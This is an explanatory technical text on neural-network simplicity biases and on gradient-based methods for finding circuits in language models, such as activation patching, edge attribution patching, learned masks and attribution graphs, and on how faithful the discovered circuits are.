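The reason is that the small network fits inside the large one in very many ways. If w is 10 and W is 1,000, a typical layer of the large network has a million weights. You need to fix only the 10,000 that feed ten chosen neurons, and the other 990,000 can take almost any value. With d = 2 and D = 10, the numerator of the bound is 200,000, although the network has about 9 million weights. This is a rigorous version of the padding argument for programs of fixed length.

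The bound still gets worse as W grows, so it is compatible with the matrix result and doesn't explain why wider networks often generalise *better*. *Deep lifts* also doesn't address which random solution gradient descent would reach. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) uses another measure of size, the norm of the weights, and argues that in a network with far more weights than it needs, random weights that fit the data probably have a small norm.

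The architecture can also remove the preference. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues' result still holds with a different loss function but disappears in an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions.

### When the general circuit is cheaper

Weight decay explicitly favours circuits that are small in one sense, having a small weight norm. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Vikrant Varma and colleagues used this to explain why a network that has memorised its training data later switches to a general solution. They call a circuit *efficient* if it produces high scores for the right answers with a small weight norm. A memorising circuit has to store something for every training example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a general circuit stays equally efficient.

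Suppose each circuit has two layers of weights that multiply each other. To double the right answer's lead over the other answers, you multiply every weight by √2, which doubles the squared norm. The squared norm is therefore proportional to the lead. Say the general circuit needs 40 units of squared norm per point of lead, and the memorising circuit needs 0.05 units per point for each training example. For a lead of 10 points, the costs are:

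| Training examples | Memorising circuit | General circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 400 |
| 800 | 400 | 400 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 |

With 2,000 examples, moving one point of lead from the memorising circuit to the general one saves 60 units and leaves the training loss unchanged. Weight decay therefore keeps shifting the lead until all of it comes from the general circuit. The network still memorises first if the memorising circuit is quicker to learn, which explains the delay before it generalises.

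With fewer than 800 examples, the preference reverses, so Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if they continued training it on a small enough part of the data. They observed this and called it *ungrokking*. They also predicted and found that networks with training sets near the crossover size could improve late but only partly. Because these predictions were new, they are much better evidence than another explanation of ordinary grokking would be.

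But the theory explains a preference for a small weight norm, which can conflict with having few parts, as when Schiffman's cores grew under continued weight decay. The theory also doesn't cover networks that grok without weight decay, unless something else in training penalises large weights.

### Moving away from an exact solution

Abudy and colleagues tested for the preference by taking recurrent networks that already solved a task exactly, training them further, and checking whether they kept that solution. Each network had to predict the next symbol in strings from a formal language, with exactly the right probabilities. They built two of the six starting networks by hand and took the other four from earlier evolutionary searches.

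In one experiment, an evolutionary search could change a network's weights but not its architecture. The search minimised either the loss plus one of three penalties, or the loss alone with a generous cap on the network's description length. L1 penalises the absolute values of the weights, and L2 penalises their squares, much like weight decay. The table shows how far the final loss on test strings was above the best possible value.

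| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in order | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Matched brackets of one kind | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Matched brackets of two kinds | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
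| A fragment of English | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

The networks left the exact solution because it was not the best fit to a finite sample. In the first language, the true probability that another *a* follows an *a* is 0.7. If this happened 71% of the time in the roughly 500 training strings, changing the network's probability to 0.71 would save about 0.6 bits on the training data. Writing 71/100 instead of 7/10 takes at least 7 more bits, so a description-length penalty rules out the change. L2 regularization penalizes the two numbers almost equally.

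Penalizing description length doesn't always preserve the exact solution, though. When the search could also change the architecture, the network for two kinds of bracket shrank from 579 bits to 327, but its test loss rose to 2.0% above the optimum.

These experiments tell us more about the penalties than about gradient descent. Description length has no useful gradient, so Abudy and colleagues couldn't test it with gradient descent. They tested the other penalties that way on the three simplest languages, and the networks drifted only slightly. For one kind of bracket, the gap grew from 0.8% to 1.0% with no penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. The penalties probably widened the gap more because exact solutions often need large weights. Two of the starting networks for this test contain weights of 15, each of which adds 225 to the L2 term. Abudy and colleagues tried only one penalty strength,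 so a weaker penalty might have caused less drift.

The drift shows that these exact, compact networks were not minima of the usual training objectives. So if gradient descent finds such a network from a random start, the reason can't be that the network scores better on those objectives than every nearby network.

### Shortest networks generalise, but training may not find them

The shortest-program argument has a counterpart for neural networks. Chatterjee and Sudijono consider data whose labels come from a short program. They prove that, with high probability, a ReLU network with the shortest description among those that fit the data has a low error rate on new inputs. Descriptions are written in a code in which repeated stretches of weights take few bits. The proof translates the program into a network, which guarantees that a network with a short description exists, and then applies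 the same counting argument used for short programs.

One of their examples is testing whether a number between 1 and N is prime. With n random training examples, the chance of a mistake on a new number is at most proportional to (ln N)/n. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so always answering "not prime" is already right most of the time, and the guarantee improves on that meaningfully only when n is much larger than (ln N)². For numbers up to a billion, (ln N)² is about 430, so a tiny fraction of the billion cases is enough, ignoring constants that depend on the length of the program.

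But the theorem assumes we already have the shortest network and doesn't show how to find it. Gradient descent doesn't minimise description length, and the random parities it fails to learn have very short descriptions. With 30 input bits, a parity can be described by a short program plus 30 bits that mark the relevant inputs. RSA decryption, which no known method can learn efficiently, also has a short program once the key is included. So training doesn't seem to favour short descriptions in general strongly enough to find them whenever they exist.

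### Forcing circuits to be small

Researchers can require small circuits if ordinary training doesn't reliably produce them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually lowered the share of weights that could stay nonzero, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Gradients are still computed for all the weights, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again.

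To measure circuit size, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons and channels (single dimensions of the residual stream or of an attention head) that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of 86%. They fixed everything outside the set at its average value. When sparse and ordinary models were equally good at predicting code, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections. Deleting the circuit and keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance on the task.

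One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies the value that gives its type to the end of the string.

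Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than a single bracket gives among 10. If the model works this way, it should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. A small circuit can thus be an approximation that fails on longer inputs, unlike the exact counters in Abudy and colleagues' networks.

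Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity, and the third, which tracks the type of a variable, was only partly readable. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability. With the model's size held fixed, removing more weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability.

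The sixteenfold difference is evidence against a strong preference for few connections, because ordinary training reached the same loss with much larger circuits. But the difference may exaggerate how complicated the dense models are, because the number of connections depends on the choice of coordinates, as it did in the recurrent networks that MIPS turned into code.

Gao and colleagues tested whether sparse circuits correspond to anything in a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate each layer's activity from one to the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker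 effect. They call these results preliminary.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights in one of Gao and colleagues' coding models, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an understandable role by themselves in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones. Even so, one weight can contribute to many circuits and do something different in each.

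## How are gradients used to find the circuit inside a trained network?

Gao and colleagues trained their sparse models to have small circuits, but most language models have dense weights and weren't trained to be easy to interpret. To find circuits in these models, researchers keep the weights fixed and use the gradient to help estimate how the output would change if some part of the network had a different value.

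### A circuit found by hand

One of the most studied circuits in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found this circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They measured performance by the *logit difference*, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

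A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit does this in three steps:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, provide the same signal by another route.
2. At the end of the sentence, *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) read this signal and pass it to the heads in step 3, which then attend less to "John".
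3. *Name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name and raise its score.

The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over when the ordinary ones are missing. In total, it has 26 heads in seven groups. When Wang and colleagues fixed all the other heads at average values, the circuit still produced 87% of the logit difference. They left the MLP layers in place, and the model can't do the task without them.

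If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the longer text wasn't the cause.

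### Activation patching

The main tool for finding such a circuit is activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a *corrupted* sentence that lacks the information of interest, and save all the internal values. For example, changing the second "John" to "Sally" removes the repetition.
2. Run the model on the original, *clean* sentence, but replace one head's output with its saved value.
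3. Measure the change in the logit difference.

If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.0, the head's effect is −1.5. This is a causal test because only the head's output has changed directly. Setting that output to zero would be simpler, but it can disrupt the model even if the head carries no relevant information, because later parts of the model may depend on the output's usual average.

A head can affect the answer directly or through other heads. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues used *path patching*, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. They worked backwards from the output, starting with the heads that had the largest direct effect, the name movers. They then looked for heads that affected what the name movers attend to and found the S-inhibition heads. They continued in this way back to the duplicate-token heads.

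The backup name movers show how patching can mislead. Removing all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backups took over. An effect near zero therefore doesn't prove that a part is unused. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network.

Activation patching also needs a separate run for every component. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so testing them takes 156 runs for each pair of sentences. Testing the edges between them takes far more, because there are 32,491. Each component can read from the input embedding and every earlier component, and a head reads three times, for its query, key and value. That gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the output.

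### A greedy search over edges

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and works back from the output:

1. Replace the value on one edge with its corrupted value.
2. Run the model and compare its predictions with those of the full model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and grows as they move apart.
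3. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge corrupted. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge.

ACDC's search is greedy because it never reconsiders an edge. But it tests each edge in the graph as pruned so far, so it can keep one of two redundant edges. Suppose two edges carry the same signal and either one is enough. If you patch them separately in the full model, neither patch has an effect, so you might discard both. ACDC discards the first, and patching the second then has an effect, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works, but it contains only half of the mechanism, and the order of the tests determines which half.

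In one test task, the model had to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Here ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. For the indirect-object task, the circuit Conmy and colleagues show contains only heads from the known circuit. But ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its measure, because removing them increases that difference. When it used the KL divergence instead, it kept them only at very low thresholds.

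### One gradient instead of thousands of runs

In 2023, Neel Nanda proposed estimating all the patching effects at once with a gradient. Let M be the metric, such as the logit difference, let a be an activation on the clean sentence, and let a′ be its value on the corrupted one. If M changed along a straight line as the activation moved from a to a′, its slope at a would be enough to calculate the effect:

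M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a.

This is called *attribution patching*. One forward pass on each sentence gives every a and a′, and one backward pass on the clean sentence gives every slope, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of parts. Mozer and Smolensky's relevance estimate is the special case in which a′ is 0.

A head's output is a vector, so you multiply each entry of the change in output by the matching entry of the gradient and add the results. Suppose the output changes from (2, −1) on the clean sentence to (0.5, 0) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.8, 0.4). The change is (−1.5, 1), so the estimated effect is −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8.

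*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended the estimate to edges, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of an edge from component u to component v is the change in u's output times the gradient of the metric with respect to v's *input*. Suppose two later components read the output of the head above, and the gradients at their inputs are (0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). The edge scores are then −0.8 and 0, so the head's whole estimated effect goes through the first edge. In GPT-2 small, 157 output changes and 445 input gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges.

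To build a circuit, Syed and colleagues kept the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign. On three tasks with known circuits, EAP did better overall than ACDC at picking out the known edges, though ACDC with the KL divergence won on one of them. (They say that the number of runs ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of components, but the published algorithm tests each edge only once.)

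This success is surprising because EAP's estimates weren't very accurate. On a task about completing Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. EAP can still find a circuit if it gives the important edges larger scores than the rest. The known circuits are imperfect because people found them by hand, so matching them doesn't prove that a circuit is correct. Running EAP and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone.

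### When the slope is zero

Attribution patching fails badly when an activation has already had its full effect on the metric. Suppose the metric is min(a, 1), where the activation a is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value changes the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the metric is flat at a = 3, so the slope is 0 and the estimated effect is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, even though the metric depends entirely on a.

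The slope is 0 as the activation falls from 3 to 1, then 1 as it falls to 0, so its average over the whole path is 1/3. Using this average instead of the slope at 3 gives (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which is the true effect. For a single activation, this always works if you average over enough points, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change.

This averaging is known as *integrated gradients*, and researchers first used it to measure the importance of a network's inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG, which saves time by moving all the activations together. EAP-IG mixes the embeddings of the clean and corrupted sentences in five proportions, runs the model on each mixture, and averages the gradients. This scores every edge with five backward passes, but it is no longer exact, because the activations don't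 move one at a time. Five points can also be too few. In the example, setting a to 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 gives an average slope of 1/5, so the estimate is −0.6.

EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence as the metric. On the clean sentence, the unchanged model's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so every slope is zero and EAP can't rank anything. EAP-IG uses slopes from the mixed sentences, which are nonzero.

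Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by faithfulness instead of by overlap with a known circuit. They run the circuit with every other edge corrupted and score it as

(circuit − corrupted model) / (full model − corrupted model).

If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0 for the fully corrupted one and 2.1 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.6.

EAP's circuits for subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys on the cabinet are", were completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP layer. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score and found much better circuits. But on the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while scores from actual activation patching quickly gave circuits above 0.8. So zero slopes explain some of EAP's failures, but apparently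 not its failure on the indirect-object task.

EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the true patching effects than EAP's did, although its errors weren't consistently smaller. EAP-IG was mainly better at identifying the few dozen most important edges.

### Letting gradient descent choose the subgraph

All the methods so far score or test one edge at a time. *Learned masks* let gradient descent choose a whole set of edges together. Each edge gets an adjustable number z, and carries the value

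z × clean + (1 − z) × corrupted.

When an edge's mask z is 1, the edge works normally, and when z is 0, it carries only corrupted information. Gradient descent adjusts the masks, but not the model's weights, so that the masked model's predictions match the full model's. A penalty pushes as many masks as possible towards 0. Rounding each mask to 0 or 1 at the end leaves a subgraph. This is the same kind of relaxation as in the logic gate networks, but it chooses which edges to keep instead of which gates to use.

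It also has the same weakness. Suppose two edges with masks z₁ and z₂ carry the same signal, and the output is min(z₁ + z₂, 1). Masks of ½ and ½ give the full output, and an ordinary penalty on z₁ + z₂ counts them the same as one full edge. But rounding both down removes the signal. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reduces this problem by drawing the masks at random during training from a distribution that favours values of exactly 0 or 1. In GPT-2 small, the method found circuits that were as faithful as those found by earlier methods but had less than half as many edges.

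Learned masks need more computation than gradient scores. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* used 32 H100 processors to find a circuit in CodeLlama-13B, and notes that EAP is faster with few examples. The circuits in large models can still have hundreds of edges, which is a lot for a person to interpret.

With enough freedom to delete connections, gradient descent can also build a circuit that the network wasn't using. Conmy and colleagues tested an earlier mask method, Subnetwork Probing, on a network whose trained weights they had reset, so there was no trained circuit to find. When the masks set parts to zero, the method still found subgraphs that improved performance on the task. Ramanujan and colleagues used the same effect to make an image classifier out of random weights.

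### Better slopes

*RelP* (2025) keeps the speed of attribution patching but changes how the backward pass computes slopes. It uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides the credit for an output among the parts of each layer so that the total stays the same. One rule replaces an activation function with a straight line from the origin to its current value. For min(a, 1) at a = 3, that line has a slope of 1/3, which gives the correct effect of −1.

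The rule works here only because the corrupted value is 0. If it were 2, the metric would stay at 1 and the true effect would be 0, as the ordinary gradient correctly predicts, but relevance patching would give (2 − 3) × 1/3 = −1/3. Whether relevance patching improves the estimates therefore has to be tested on real models. On 100 indirect-object prompts in eight models, *RelP* reports closer agreement with activation patching, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The choice of method greatly affects which circuit is found. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found that circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task shared on average only 23% of their combined components.

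Attention creates a different problem because the softmax divides a fixed total among positions, so when one position loses attention, the others gain it. Suppose two positions have attention scores of 5 and both carry the value 1, while a third has a score of 0 and carries the value 0. The head outputs 0.997. Lowering one of the high scores to 0 hardly changes the output, because the attention moves to the other position with the same value. Lowering both reduces the output to 0.667, a drop of 0.33, but the gradient estimates for the two changes add up to a drop of only 0.017.

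*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this *attention self-repair*. Its method, GIM, computes the softmax's gradients as if attention were spread more evenly, so they don't vanish when two positions can replace each other. GIM also treats normalisation factors as constants in the backward pass and rescales gradients where the network multiplies values together. It therefore aims to measure what matters when several parts change together, which may differ from the effect of patching one part.

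### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead tried to estimate the effect of each single patch more accurately. A straight line is the first term of a Taylor series, and the next term adds half the curvature times the square of the change:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a + ½ × (a′ − a)² × ∂²M/∂a².

For example, if M is a², changing a from 3 to 2 changes M by −5. The slope at 3 is 6, so the first term gives −6. The curvature is 2, so the second term adds 1 and makes the estimate exact. When a is a vector, a second backward pass computes the curvature in the direction of the patch without calculating the full table of second derivatives.

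The correction adds nothing for min(a, 1) at a = 3, where the slope and curvature are both zero. It can also overshoot when the change is large. Zhang and Wang therefore have a version that splits the change into several smaller steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at each one.

They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. In neurons, the curvature of the activation function was almost unrelated to the curvature that mattered, so correcting for the activation function's curvature made the estimates much worse.

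The table shows some of their results. It gives the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Here, "averaged gradients" means moving each head's activation separately in ten steps, unlike in EAP-IG.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Averaged gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
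| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-2, greater than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |

The one-step correction helped on 13 of 14 combinations of model and task but doubled the error on the other. Zhang and Wang say it reduces errors for attention heads by 72–90%, but only one row of their full table shows a reduction that large. The factual tasks remain difficult for every method. GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations, but this isn't necessarily a failure, because GIM is designed to find faithful circuits.

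With both methods using ten backward passes per head, the five-step correction beat averaged gradients on two of nine tasks and tied on the other seven. The researchers call averaged gradients infeasible on models with 8 billion parameters or more. But they ran the five-step correction on those models, and by their own count it also needs ten backward passes per head.

In the GPT-2 indirect-object circuit, head 11 in layer 4 has the seventh-largest effect according to activation patching, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. A circuit made of the top 20 heads by attribution patching would therefore leave it out. The correction moves it up to 12th, so the circuit would include it.

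You don't need to correct every head. Dividing the second-order term by the first-order term gives a rough measure of how unreliable an estimate is. This ratio is 0.17 in the a² example and 1.32 for head 11. In Pythia-410M, 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half had ratios above 0.3, but almost two-thirds of the estimates with ratios above 0.3 were not that far off.

### Searching without corrupted sentences

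Every method so far needs a corrupted sentence for each clean one, and the choice can change the circuit that it finds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, rank heads using paraphrases instead:

1. Write 100 examples of a task and five paraphrases of each.
2. For each example, compute the gradient of the task's error with respect to the model's *weights*, and average it over the paraphrases. This cancels out some of the effects of wording.
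3. For the heads in each layer, find a few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these gradients. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, does this. Do the same for each MLP layer.
4. Score each head by how much of these directions lies in its own weights, multiplied by how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way.

On the indirect-object task, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit, as they did with EAP-IG. Ten heads chosen at random from the model's 144 would include about two from the circuit. Using only the size of the gradients or only the consistency of their direction worked much worse on the six tasks shown, so the shared directions seem to matter. However, the evidence comes from two small models, and the method still needs a wrong answer to compare with the right one.

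The method uses the same gradient as training, which shows where changing the weights would improve the answer, but not necessarily which parts produce the answer now. In the min(a, 1) example, the weights that produce a have a gradient of zero while a is above 1, although the answer depends on them. Averaging over many examples may reduce this problem, but it doesn't remove the cause.

### Circuits made of learned features

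The methods above choose among parts that the architecture provides, such as heads and MLP layers. These parts can do several jobs at once. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues instead built circuits from learned features, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

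activity = f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + … + error.

Each direction d is a *feature*, and f is how strongly it is active. Training the autoencoder keeps the error small and most f values at zero, which often produces features a person can describe, such as "plural noun". This training leaves the language model's weights unchanged, unlike the weight-sparse training Gao and colleagues used.

Attribution patching also works on features. Suppose a "plural noun" feature has strength 4 on "The keys on the cabinet" and 0 on "The key on the cabinet", and each unit of the feature raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by 0.3. The estimated effect of changing the feature from 4 to 0 is (0 − 4) × 0.3 = −1.2. Marks and colleagues mostly used averaged gradients to handle features whose slope is misleading. They also included the dictionary's reconstruction error as a node, since the model may depend on information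 that the dictionary misses.

In Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement tasks, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison slightly overstates the features' advantage, because they come from a large dictionary that had to be learned first.

They also used a feature circuit to correct a classifier. They had trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it relied heavily on gender. After they removed the features whose descriptions related to gender, the classifier identified professions much better in balanced data. This is useful evidence that the descriptions matched what the features did.

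### Following one answer

Autoencoder features describe a layer's activity but not how an MLP layer computes it. A *transcoder* describes both by predicting the MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse set of features. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the MLP layers with transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. They used the resulting *replacement model* to draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt.

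To draw the graph, researchers fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the errors. If an earlier feature has strength 3 and each unit adds 0.4 to a later feature's input, the edge between them is 1.2. Because the connections are linear, the slope gives each contribution exactly. But the edge describes the replacement model, which might compute the answer differently from the original.

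In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". After they grouped similar features, the main paths in the graph were:

1. "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
2. "Capital" and "state" activate features that promote the name of a capital city.
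3. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin".

There was also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine the two-step route with a simple association.

To check the graph, Lindsey and colleagues changed features in the original model. Suppressing the Texas features lowered the probability of "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce the capital of California, so this is strong evidence that the middle step exists, though it doesn't show that every edge in the graph is right.

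The replacement model leaves out a lot. The best version for one 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The graph for a particular prompt reproduces the original output exactly, but only because it adds back the errors, which remain unexplained. Making the graph readable also requires deleting many small edges and grouping features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues said that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

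Fixing the attention patterns leaves out a particularly important part of the indirect-object circuit. A graph of the Mary and John sentence could show a name mover copying "Mary" to the output, but not why it attended to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads influence the output mainly by changing what the name movers attend to, so the graph would miss their main contribution. Anthropic researchers later extended attribution graphs to explain attention scores in terms of pairs of features.

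## How far can a discovered circuit be trusted?

Replacing Texas with California tested one step in one attribution graph. To judge a whole circuit, researchers usually combine faithfulness with two other criteria that Wang and colleagues applied to their indirect-object circuit:

- **Completeness.** The circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. If you remove the same parts from the circuit and from the model, the two should still behave alike.
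- **Minimality.** The circuit has no parts it could do without.

A circuit can be faithful and minimal but still incomplete, as when ACDC keeps only one of two redundant edges. Removing that edge breaks the circuit, but the full model still works using the other edge. Minimality matters because the full model is always faithful and complete.

### The ablation is part of the question

To run a circuit by itself, you have to decide what the missing parts should output, and this choice can change the circuit's score. For example, the compiled program from earlier calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. Its attention head gets is_x from an MLP layer and position codes directly from the input. Suppose a proposed circuit leaves out the direct connection. On "x a c x" the right outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

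- *Resampling* fills the connection with its value on another input, such as "c x a a". The position codes are the same for every input, so the head still knows which letters came earlier, and the circuit gets all four outputs right.
- *Zero ablation* fills it with zeros, so the head can't tell positions apart. If it spreads its attention evenly over the four letters, it outputs 1/2 everywhere, which is right at only two positions.

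In tests by Conmy and colleagues, discovery methods seemed to miss part of this program's circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains why. Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, which is correct for zero ablation, but had tested methods based on resampling. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resampling and made every method score edges, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

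The indirect-object circuit has the same problem. Its score of 87% came from setting whole heads to average values at particular word positions. But Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of edges, so it makes more sense to ablate edges. Ablating edges gave a median score well above 100%, which means the circuit typically gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, as did using resampled values instead of averages.

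A circuit's score also depends on whether you average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. If you calculate a percentage for each prompt first, you get 50% and 300%, which average 175%. A circuit can therefore look perfect on average without matching the model on any prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

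They conclude that the choice of ablation method partly defines the task. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences already leads the model to output a name, so this method tests only how the model chooses between the names. Both methods are valid, but a faithfulness score means little unless you know which one the researchers used.

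### A common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) at least lets researchers compare discovery methods under the same rules. The benchmark covers four tasks (indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions) and four language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. All methods use the same corrupted inputs, and the final scores come from a private test set, which contains new names for the indirect-object task.

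For each method, the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and draws a curve through the results. It then calculates two scores:

- The *circuit performance ratio* is the area under the curve. It rewards finding parts that help with the task.
- The *circuit-model distance* is the area between the curve and 1. It rewards matching the model, including its mistakes, so 0 is best.

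Suppose faithfulness is 0.6 for the smaller half of the circuit sizes and 1.4 for the larger half. The performance ratio is then 1.0, which looks like a perfect match, but the distance is 0.4.

The table gives the distance for some of the methods. The last column comes from a separate test, explained below, in which higher is better.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
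|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, mixed inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, mixed activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG with mixed inputs did best on average by both measures. Its lead over plain EAP is small, though. Over the eleven combinations of model and task, the average distance is 0.068 for EAP-IG with mixed inputs and 0.075 for plain EAP.

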